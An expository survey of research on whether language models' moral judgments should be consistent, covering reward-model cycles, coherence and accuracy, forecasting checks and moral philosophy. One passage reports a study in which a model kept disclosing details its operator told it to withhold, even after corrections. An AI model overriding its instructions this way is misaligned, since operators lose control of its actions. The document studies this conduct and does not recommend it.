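A model's expectations about likely text can improve its judgments when the details of a case are hard to interpret. Suppose 95% of the lies that users describe are wrong and 5% are justified, and the model's reading of the details gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Of 1,000 lies, the model would correctly read 40 of the 50 justified ones as justified, but it would also misread 190 of the 950 wrong ones as justified. A lie that it reads as justified is therefore still probably wrong. The model would be right 95% of the time if it condemned every lie, but only 80% of the time if it followed its reading.

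The first model is more accurate overall but misjudges every justified lie. Its advantage also depends on how many of the lies are justified. If half were, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the other model's would stay at 80%.

In a real example from *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, one test has a disproportionate number of questions with the answer "yes". Many models lean towards "yes" or "maybe", which raises their scores. Newer models tend to lean less towards "yes" and to score lower. The benefit of the bias comes from the mix of questions and would disappear if "yes", "no" and "maybe" were equally common as correct answers. A developer who looked only at this test might wrongly conclude that the bias improves medical judgment.

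Strong expectations can also interfere with logic. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds right but is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Strong expectations may contribute to this bias, but they don't seem to be enough to cause it. If the bias came directly from predicting text, pretrained models should have it, but in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the pretrained OLMo and T5 had almost none. The bias appeared after tuning, and on one of the two measures the tuned OLMo had the opposite of the human bias.

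### Learning from people who disagree

Developers usually combine judgments from many people, and a group can be inconsistent even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers, A, B and C, from best to worst:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of people prefer A to B (groups 1 and 3), two-thirds prefer B to C (groups 1 and 2), and two-thirds prefer C to A (groups 2 and 3). The majority preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, even though each person's own ranking is transitive.

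The standard reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback can't represent this cycle. It is a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer *i* a score *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and sets the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* at

*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 0.69 gives two-thirds. To match the first two majorities, A must lead B by 0.69 and B must lead C by the same amount. A then leads C by 1.39, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these same majorities to show that no set of scores can match all three. The leads of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each score is added once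 and subtracted once, but matching the data would require them to add up to 2.08.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Here it gives all three answers the same score, because each one beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other two-thirds of the time. This removes the cycle, but it also removes the information about which answer people prefer in each pair. If we use the model to predict which of two answers a random person will choose, it is right half the time. A model that kept the cycle could predict the majority's choice for each pair and be right two-thirds of the time.

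Some of this loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model's equal scores, not from transitivity. The ranking A, B, C is transitive and predicts a random person's choice correctly 56% of the time, because it matches the choices of two-thirds of people on two pairs and one-third of people on the other.

The standard method can reduce accuracy even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Standard reward training in effect uses a *Borda count*, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. The ranking blue, red, green is just as consistent, and it predicts a random person's choice between two options 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the Borda ranking.

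Dong and colleagues also show that more cycles can appear when a reward model has more detailed information about the answers. Suppose a model can't distinguish A from C, so it treats them as one answer. No cycle appears, because people are evenly split on average between B and the combined answer, but the model also can't learn that most people prefer C to A. If the model has enough detail to distinguish A from C, the cycle appears. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the prediction error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

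*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model predicts better when it can represent cycles. The model adds a second term to the difference between two scores. In the three-group example, the scores would be equal and the extra term would be 0.69 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A, which gives the correct probability for each pair. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this design did slightly better than the Bradley–Terry model, with a gain of 1.23% for a version built on Gemma-2B-it. The design did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers, so better handling of ties may explain some of the gain.

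A cycle may help to predict a random person's choice, but it isn't anyone's moral view. With each user's group as an input, a model could predict every choice correctly and give each user consistent answers. But pairwise comparisons alone don't reveal the groups, because the same two-thirds majorities would appear if everyone were alike and chose partly at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers need rankings of at least three answers to identify the different types of people.

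*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a different approach, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. With the three groups, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. This treats the groups equally, but a user who asks the same question twice may get different advice.

Disagreement between consistent people can't explain most of the unstable moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues measured. Such disagreement would produce a mixture of rankings, but most of their sets of choices did not fit a mixture.

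### What happens when researchers remove a bias?

*CogBias* includes one of the closest existing tests of whether biases are useful. The researchers gave two models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and recorded each model's internal activations. The average difference in activations between the two prompts gives a direction associated with the bias. Subtracting a multiple of that direction from the activations while the model answers should weaken the bias.

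Targeting the models' biases reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama 3.3 70B's average score on 25 other tests fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen2.5-72B lost 19 points when the researchers targeted biases of judgment, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and 10.8 points when they targeted biases from how information is presented. It lost only 1.1 points for biases in choosing between survey answers and 0.3 points for social stereotypes.

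Qwen's larger losses may not mean that the shortcuts were useful, because subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the reduction in bias, and probably much of the lost ability, came from disturbing the model's internal state, whatever the direction. If the shortcuts were essential, Llama should also have lost more than a point. The 25 tests covered areas such as medicine, reasoning and safety, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar moral cases.

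In Huang's results on moral dilemmas, the biases caused by the answer format all became small when Claude Opus 5 reasoned at length, while its separate ratings of the dilemmas changed by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model could therefore lose these biases with almost no change in its moral views. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether its judgments became more accurate, but such a small change makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely.

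None of these experiments removed a bias and then measured accuracy on unfamiliar moral cases. The cyclic reward model provides the only direct comparison on held-out data for any of the five causes, and that comparison covered preferences between chatbot answers in general. To test whether order effects are a by-product of learning from context, researchers could train a model until the order of two reasons no longer changes its advice, then check whether it still updates its answer when a later message corrects an earlier one. To test the value of strong expectations, they would need to measure accuracy separately on common and rare cases, because weakening those expectations could improve judgments about justified lies while lowering average accuracy.

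## Does making judgments coherent make them more accurate?

Making a set of judgments coherent means changing at least one of them, and the change can make the set more accurate or less accurate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that anyone with limited time to think often has to accept some incoherence to judge well. But there is a theorem that any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate, whatever the truth is.

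### A better rule that goes in circles

Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of someone choosing between three cars:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A simple rule is to compare prices and look at safety only if the prices are equal. This rule always picks the cheapest car, so its choices are transitive, but it would give up three safety stars to save a dollar. A more sensible rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. A and B differ in price by $400, so this rule picks A on safety. B and C differ by $800, so it picks B, again on safety. But A and C differ by $1,200, so it picks C on price, and the choices form a cycle.

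Suppose each star is worth $600 to the buyer. Then A is the best car and C the worst. The cheapest-car rule gives the wrong answer for all three pairs, while the cyclic rule gives the right answer for two. Its only mistake, choosing C over A, creates the cycle. A buyer who added up the value of price and safety would be coherent and right about all three pairs. Thorstad replies that people with limited time often can't consider everything they know. That reply is convincing for a purchase with dozens of features, but not for three cars with two features each.

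The same can happen with judgments of fact. Take-the-best stops at the first cue on which two cities differ. Thorstad considers a version that stops only when one city is ahead by two cues, and constructs three cities for which it judges A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. C beats A on the first two cues, so the rule never reaches the remaining three, which all favour A. Thorstad expects this version to be more accurate than take-the-best because it relies less on a single cue. This is uncertain, because the rule turns into tallying as the required lead grows, and tallying predicted less accurately than take-the-best in Gigerenzer and Brighton's 20 data sets.

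One cause of the trade-off is that people do better with a variety of strategies, which can give conflicting answers. Thorstad imagines a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, chooses the muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit. Over the months, the muesli boxes shrink and their price rises. When the shopper finally compares the cereals again, they choose the granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. A shopper who applied one quick rule every week, such as "buy the higher-quality cereal", would never contradict the previous week's choice but would still be buying overpriced muesli. The contradiction itself doesn't help the first shopper, who would have done better to switch earlier, but is a side effect of not thinking hard every week.

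The other cause is complexity. Thorstad observes in *Accuracy and Coherence* that researchers find incoherence most often in the most sophisticated animals, especially humans. A complex thinker decides which information to consult and how long to deliberate, and so may treat the same thing differently on two occasions. The car rule used safety for two pairs but not for the third. Similarly, a language model that reasons longer about questions that look difficult could reach different verdicts on short and long descriptions of the promise case. Thorstad supports both explanations with examples but doesn't measure how often the trade-off occurs.

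### A move that always helps

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.6 as well. Exactly one of them is true, so the two numbers should add up to 1. We can score them by squared error, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If the claim is true, the total error is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If the claim is false, the two terms swap places and the total is still 0.52. Moving both numbers to 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The forecaster can therefore reduce the error without knowing whether the claim is true.

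A diagram with the probability of the claim on the horizontal axis and the probability of its negation on the vertical axis shows why. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), where the claim is true, to (0, 1), where it is false. The squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the endpoint that matches the truth. The nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the segment between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the forecast to either endpoint is therefore 0.02, the squared length of that segment, plus 0.50, the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to the endpoint. Moving the forecast to the nearest point on the line, which mathematicians call *projection*, removes the 0.02.

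Bruno de Finetti, James Joyce and others proved that this works for any number of related claims. With more claims, the coherent sets can form a solid region instead of a line, but moving to the nearest point in it always reduces the squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. Moving only part of the way also helps, and at 0.55 and 0.55 the error is 0.505. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses Julia Staffel's argument that a partial move also reduces the sure losses a bettor could inflict on the forecaster, which are similar to losses from a money pump.

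Other ways of becoming coherent are not guaranteed to reduce the error. If the forecaster moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the error falls to 0.02 if the claim is true but rises to 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 if it is false. This move lowers the average error only if claims of this kind are true more than about 69% of the time. Even keeping the first number and changing the second to 0.4 raises the error to 0.72 if the claim is false.

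The guarantee also depends on imposing the right constraint. Suppose the two statements are "it is permissible to break the promise" and "it is permissible to keep it". Both could be true. In that case, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 have an error of 0.32, and forcing them to add up to 1 by moving both to 0.5 raises it to 0.50. (Philosophers disagree about which constraints moral truths obey.)

Repairing yes-or-no judgments can make them less accurate, because they can't be adjusted partway. The buyer has to reverse at least one of the car choices to break the cycle. Reversing the choice of C over A makes all three right, but reversing either of the others leaves only one right. A buyer who reversed one at random would get about 56% of the pairs right on average, down from 67% before the repair.

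Coherent beliefs can still be false, as in the AIDS example. Daoust (2020) discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny's conclusion that there is no reason to be consistent, because what matters is having true beliefs.

### How both results can be true

The theorem compares two sets of numbers for the same claims, while Thorstad compares procedures for producing judgments. Suppose a well-informed but careless forecaster assigns probability 0.8 to a true claim and 0.3 to its negation, for an error of 0.13. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is coherent but has an error of 0.50. The careless procedure is much more accurate, but projection still improves its answers, changing them to 0.75 and 0.25 and reducing the error to 0.125.

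So developers can often use the more accurate procedure and then correct its answers. This takes extra work, and they have to collect the related judgments first. A model may give one user a 60% probability for a claim and another user a 60% probability for its negation, and nobody will notice the conflict unless a developer asks both questions.

Neither result shows how a corrected forecaster will judge new cases. Projection improves only the answers it corrects. If a developer trains a model on those corrected answers, the training may change its answers to other questions in ways the theorem doesn't cover. New evidence may also make a nearly coherent learner less coherent. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that standard Bayesian updating can have this effect on an incoherent person, depending on what they observe. For example, someone might give 10% to thunder with rain,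 10% to thunder without rain, and 25% to thunder. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 5 percentage points. If the person then hears thunder and updates by dividing each 10% by 25%, rain and no rain each get 40%, and the total is 20 points short of 100%.

### Correcting people's estimates

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) tested whether coherence can improve human estimates. They asked 58 psychology students for the probabilities of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The researchers adjusted each student's answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. They then averaged the adjusted answers across students,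 giving more weight to those whose original answers were more coherent.

The theorem guarantees that the first step reduces squared error. The second step tests whether coherent people know more, which mathematics can't settle. One common formula sets a person's weight at e<sup>−β*d*</sup>, where *d* is how far their answers are from coherence and β controls the penalty. With β = 10, someone who answers 0.6 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation (*d* = 0.14) gets about a quarter of the weight of someone whose answers add up to 1. Weighting of this kind made the group's answers more accurate than a simple average did.

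Other researchers have used the approach on larger and more practical problems. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* combined nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible improved accuracy more than coherent adjustment did alone. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, applied coherence correction to intelligence analysts' estimates.

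In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers together with data from 2,858 people who had solved statistical problems. They propose two explanations for why coherence indicates accuracy. In statistical problems, the right answer follows from the laws of probability, so breaking those laws causes errors directly. In general-knowledge questions, coherence results from knowledge, since someone who knows that Armstrong was first will find it easy to give matching answers about Aldrin.

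Earlier studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy, and neither did the survey of economists that Arkes and colleagues describe. Collins and colleagues attribute some of the earlier results to small samples and a measure of coherence that let opposite errors cancel. But in their own study, giving extra weight to coherent people sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when the penalty for incoherence was severe. Coherence on one task predicted accuracy on another only to a limited extent, and it was less useful when the way of asking made coherence trivially easy. This last finding suggests that if developers train a model to be coherent, its coherence may stop being a sign of what it knows.

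### Consistency checks for forecasting models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether more consistent models forecast better and whether making a model more consistent improves its forecasts. Its opening example is a model that gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. If the model paid 60 cents for a bet worth $1 if a given party wins, a trader could sell it one bet on each party, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1. The researchers measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a similar market, and also by a statistical test.

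They used ten checks. One requires a question and its paraphrase to get the same probability. Another requires the probability of *A*, multiplied by the probability of *B* given *A*, to equal the probability of both. The forecasters were models available in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1. They answered questions from prediction markets and news reports whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended.

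More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across all checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and squared error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlation was strongest for the check on conditional probabilities, between 0.69 and 0.92. For the check on negations, it was 0.60 and 0.67 on the market questions but −0.36 and −0.13 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. They excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have exaggerated the link.

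One experiment tested whether consistency itself improves accuracy, using a forecaster built around GPT-4o-mini. Given a question, the forecaster generates a related one, such as its negation, gets a forecast for each, and adjusts the two forecasts until they are consistent. It then returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. Repeating this procedure made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably make it more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

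The theorem guarantees a smaller total error across the related questions, but the error on a single question can still grow. When the probabilities given to the claim and its negation both move from 0.6 to 0.5 and the claim is true, the error on the claim rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error on its negation falls from 0.36 to 0.25. A user who asked only about the claim gets a worse forecast.

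The adjustment can also leave a forecaster inconsistent. Suppose the forecaster gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. Adjusting each question against the next moves the first two forecasts to about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still about 0.1 apart. By contrast, a model that answered 0.5 to every question would pass the checks on paraphrases and negations. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

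### Learning from answers that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with a broader kind of consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, labels a set of examples without human help and then trains a model on the labels. It looks for labels with a high value of

*U* = α*P* − *I*

*P* measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts violations of simple logical rules, and α sets the balance between them. The search usually starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, chooses the label that best fits the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it occasionally accepts a worse score, which helps it escape a poor start.

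The method's results depend mostly on the first term. Under the logical rule, lying can be more harmless than honesty, or honesty more harmless than lying, but not both. The same applies to cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labels that rate lying and cheating as more harmless therefore satisfy the rule just as well as labels that favour honesty and correct code. The method chooses the labels that favour honesty and correct code because the pretrained model has already learned how people use the word "harmless".

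Wen and colleagues tested the trained models on new examples of the same kinds:

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The last task is the closest to moral judgment, and its answers count as right if they match the majority vote of four people. An earlier method, which looked for logically consistent opposites in a model's internal activations, reached only 67%, 63% and 53%. The researchers also used their method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

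One test shows especially clearly that consistent judgments can be inaccurate. Five people had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers were perfectly consistent, in that nobody said both that A was more likely and that B was. But they were right only 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where the accuracy comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases, which is highest when the model's expectations most closely match the process that generates the true answers. The method therefore relies on what the model learned in pretraining, and will also reproduce mistakes it learned there.

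Even when the probabilities are known exactly, the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. If we guess both of a stranger's sauces, mayonnaise twice is the most coherent guess and the most likely to be completely right. But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, compared with 30% for mayonnaise on each, so guessing mustard and ketchup gets more individual answers right on average, even though that pair is less coherent.

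Qiu and colleagues found that optimizing for coherence raised a small Llama model's accuracy on 200 held-out mathematics questions from roughly 30% to 40%. In early runs, the process sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. Mixing in answers from the original model reduced this problem.

The method can also settle on the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, because the pretrained model did not associate the sun with quality. It is more worrying when an irrelevant feature is more salient to the model than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with several related methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not run internal coherence maximization, but they included a procedure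 that needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work.

Researchers added a character who randomly agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A moral judge trained in this way could learn to agree with the user very consistently.

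Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. Ideally, a method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the political claims somewhere in between. Every method that used no labels for these tasks scored the political claims with about as much confidence as the mathematics.

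## Should a moral judge be fully consistent?

Consistency could be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as the fairness of treating users with the same problem alike. The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of ethics on a related idea, *universalizability*. It requires anyone who judges an act right to judge it right in every case with the same general features, whoever is involved. If I think I may break my promise to a friend to help a stranger, I must accept that the friend may break the same promise to me in the same circumstances.

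Nokhiz and colleagues argue that the main schools of ethics all presuppose some form of consistency. Duty-based ethics needs impartial rules, consequentialism needs a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics needs integrity of character. An agent whose commitments vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations can have none of these. But the schools disagree about which situations are equivalent. A consequentialist may see no difference between a lie and a misleading silence with the same results, while a duty-based theory may forbid only the lie.

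Consistent models are also easier to predict and harder to manipulate. Pres and colleagues expect self-consistency to make behaviour more predictable and easier to audit, since testing one wording then gives evidence about the others. If a model approves a harmful plan in 30% of wordings, a user who tries ten independently chosen wordings has about a 97% chance of getting approval at least once.

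*Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* describes how attackers exploit conflicts between the norms that developers train into a model, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. People face similar tactics, but the paper argues that deliberation makes people more resilient and that models lack a genuine capacity for it. This supports teaching models to weigh norms against each other. A fixed ranking would also remove the conflicts, but it would give the wrong answer whenever a lower-ranked norm should take priority.

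### Does alignment need a fixed target?

People disagree about which values an AI system should have, but some researchers think everyone can accept consistency as a requirement. *SaGE* (2024) called consistency crucial in moral scenarios because these often lack agreed answers. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models hold contradictory beliefs about values, argues that an agent with such beliefs has no functional value system to align with anything.

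Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) develop this argument most fully in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They define a policy as a mapping from situations to verdicts, and call it coherent if its verdicts respond to changes in the morally relevant features of a situation and otherwise stay the same. Every alignment target specifies some policy, whether it comes from rules, preferences or a constitution. A system with no coherent policy therefore can't reliably meet any target, and its good behavior in one test is little evidence of how it will behave in the next.

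The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak and has instructions to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a harmful spill. In another, a customer asks a financial company's agent about the company's data policies, and the agent has instructions to link to the online policy instead of giving details. The third concerns selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote 25 versions of each dilemma, with five paraphrases at each of five levels of seriousness, and ran each version 100 times per model.

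In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the same action 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than under another with the same facts. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between at least two paraphrases. The models responded more sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, how often the model acted stayed level or moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes rose.

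Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", which is too strong. They chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, so if the target permits both, the model meets it whichever one it picks. They also ran versions in which everyone involved preferred the same option and the relevant authorities allowed it. In the finance job, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in all of these, although its choices in the dilemma itself were unstable. A model can apparently meet a clear target and still be erratic in dilemmas. Operators still have good reason to worry about the dilemmas, since nobody can predict what the agent will do in them.

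The finance job also shows the opposite danger, that a model can be too rigid. Claude disclosed the details almost every time, while in 85% to 90% of runs Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to withhold them. Both scored about 0.8 out of 1, because any consistent policy scores well on this measure. But Claude kept disclosing even after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer asked to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that a firm preference may be the easiest way to raise their scores, so training on the scores could make models rigid. They recommend using the scores to evaluate models, not as a training reward.

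### Can an inconsistency be justified?

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke and colleagues reject the assumption that models should be morally consistent without qualification. They treat consistency as a *defeasible* norm, meaning that a model should follow it by default but may depart from it if recognizable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent. They consider recent benchmarks misguided, and potentially counterproductive, for treating consistency as an unqualified good. They would instead pay more attention to how a model reaches its verdict and allow for more than one reasonable set of values.

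One of the four, Itamar Pres, is also a lead author of *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*. The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Pres and colleagues do not want perfectly consistent models, and they warn that enforcing consistency could make models harmfully rigid on tasks that need sensitivity to context. Their general formula penalizes a model only when two inputs are related in a specified way, such as being paraphrases, and the outputs are not related in the matching way. Both papers therefore leave open the hard question of which inputs should get matching answers.

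Part of the disagreement is about the word "inconsistent". If two verdicts are inconsistent only when the cases have no relevant difference, then a good reason for judging the cases differently shows that the verdicts were consistent. *VAL-Bench* gives the example of someone who believes both that democracy is better than monarchy and that monarchy is better than democracy. The two beliefs are compatible if they apply to different contexts, but adding "as the political system for US right now" to both makes them contradictory. A benchmark can't examine every difference this way, so the criticism applies wherever the benchmark's list of irrelevant features is wrong.

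Some contradictions remain even after we account for every relevant difference between cases, and it can be reasonable to tolerate them for a while. Suppose someone holds 100 moral principles, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 37%, so this person should also believe that at least one is false. These 101 beliefs can't all be true, but dropping a principle at random would almost certainly remove a true one. It is better to keep them all until there is evidence about which are wrong. This doesn't justify switching principles based on whether a message mentions a stranger or a friend first.

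Requiring transparency raises another problem, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Pres and colleagues describe a test in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. For example, a model may give two users different advice, with the stated reason that only one user's friend had other helpers. If the advice still differs when both friends have the same number of helpers, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

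### Do moral truths fit together?

A model could use consistency to correct mistakes in its training data if truths fit together and falsehoods do not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given this as a reason to be optimistic about training on incomplete and inaccurate text. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this approach may work for subjects like geography but not for ethics.

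Queloz calls truths systematic if they are free of contradictions and support one another, so that some can be inferred from others. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X, which is not in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column or the right-hand square of the middle row. We can infer that the X is in the left-hand square of the middle row, and therefore not in the right-hand column. Where truths are systematic, a model could fill gaps in its data by inference and reject falsehoods that conflict with what it has already established.

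*Value pluralists* doubt that ethics has this structure. They hold that there are many distinct values, some of which conflict, and that no common scale or fixed order of priority settles every conflict. For example, honesty can require telling a friend that their novel is bad even when kindness requires keeping quiet. We could know everything that honesty requires and still not know how much kindness matters here.

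If pluralists are right, honesty and kindness can conflict without anyone having made a mistake. By contrast, someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris should lose confidence in both beliefs until they find the mistake. Someone who faces a conflict between honesty and kindness has to judge which matters more in this case. The value they override still matters, and they may acknowledge this with regret, an apology or compensation. A developer who filtered moral training data for consistency could therefore delete real conflicts along with the errors.

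Queloz claims only that moral truths are partly unsystematic, and they clearly have some order that a moral judge can use. For example, if it is wrong to humiliate a colleague in a meeting, it is usually wrong to do it by email. The success of Wen and colleagues' method at judging chatbot replies also supports the existence of such order, but it is weak evidence about deep conflicts between values, which are Queloz's main concern.

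Queloz also argues that unresolved conflicts leave more for the user to decide. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, and each is better in some respects. After weighing the general considerations, they still have to ask which ones matter most to them. A model can list the considerations but can't make that judgment for them.

This gives a model a good reason to advise two people differently when they face the same choice but care about different things. It also means a model should not always ignore a user's stated leaning. In a choice between careers, the leaning may reveal what the user values, but in Tennant's example about buying cheap supplies from sweatshops, it doesn't change how the workers are treated. Listing the same reasons in a different order should not change the advice, because it doesn't change what the user cares about.

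### Can someone have two conflicting obligations?

Bernard Williams, on whose work Queloz draws, held that a person can be under two real obligations and be unable to meet both. Suppose the user in the promise case ought to help the friend and ought to drive the stranger, but can't do both. Two widely held principles turn this into a contradiction:

1. If you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.
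2. If you ought to do something, you can do it.

The first principle implies that the user ought to do both things, and the second then implies that the user can, which is false. Kantians avoid the contradiction by saying that one of the obligations was only apparent. Utilitarians recognize only one obligation, to bring about the best outcome. Williams instead rejected the first principle. He held that each obligation is real but that there is no obligation to do both together.

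In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that dilemmas do not show that a moral code is inconsistent. She considered rules consistent if there is some possible situation in which everyone can obey all of them. Her example was a card game in which two players turn over cards, with black cards beating red ones and high cards beating low ones. The rules conflict when a black two meets a red ace, but they are still consistent because some shuffles never produce such a pair. "Keep your promises" and "help the injured" are consistent in the same way, since on most days nobody has to choose between them.

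This is a weak standard, because two rules could meet it and still conflict almost every day. Marcus draws a more demanding practical conclusion, that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. For example, a doctor on call could avoid promising to spend the afternoon moving furniture.

These arguments affect how researchers should count contradictions. On Williams's view, a model's judgments can include both "the user ought to drive the stranger" and "the user ought to keep the promise" without contradiction. They would be contradictory if they included both "the user ought to drive the stranger" and its negation. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, also rules out the first pair when the user can't do both acts, so a test that relies on it would count every dilemma as an inconsistency.

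Even in a dilemma, reversing the order of the sentences gives a model no reason to change its answer. The user wants to know what to do, which Williams distinguished from the question of which obligations conflict. A model can answer that both obligations are real, that the stranger's injury matters more, and that the user should phone the friend to apologize. If neither obligation matters more, it can say that either choice is acceptable.

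### When should a new detail reverse a verdict?

Particularism gives a different reason to expect verdicts to vary. Jonathan Dancy relies on an analogy with evidence to argue that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

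Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that allow them to count. Having promised to help is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is not a further reason, but if someone did force you, the promise may give you no reason at all. A few added words, such as "at gunpoint", can therefore change a verdict, and researchers have to check what an edit does in each story rather than assume that a short edit is trivial.

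A particularist can thus defend different verdicts on many cases that look alike. But Dancy accepts that two cases alike in every respect must get the same moral verdict. Telling the promise case in a different order does not make it a different case, so particularism does not justify the change from 0.9 to 0.4.

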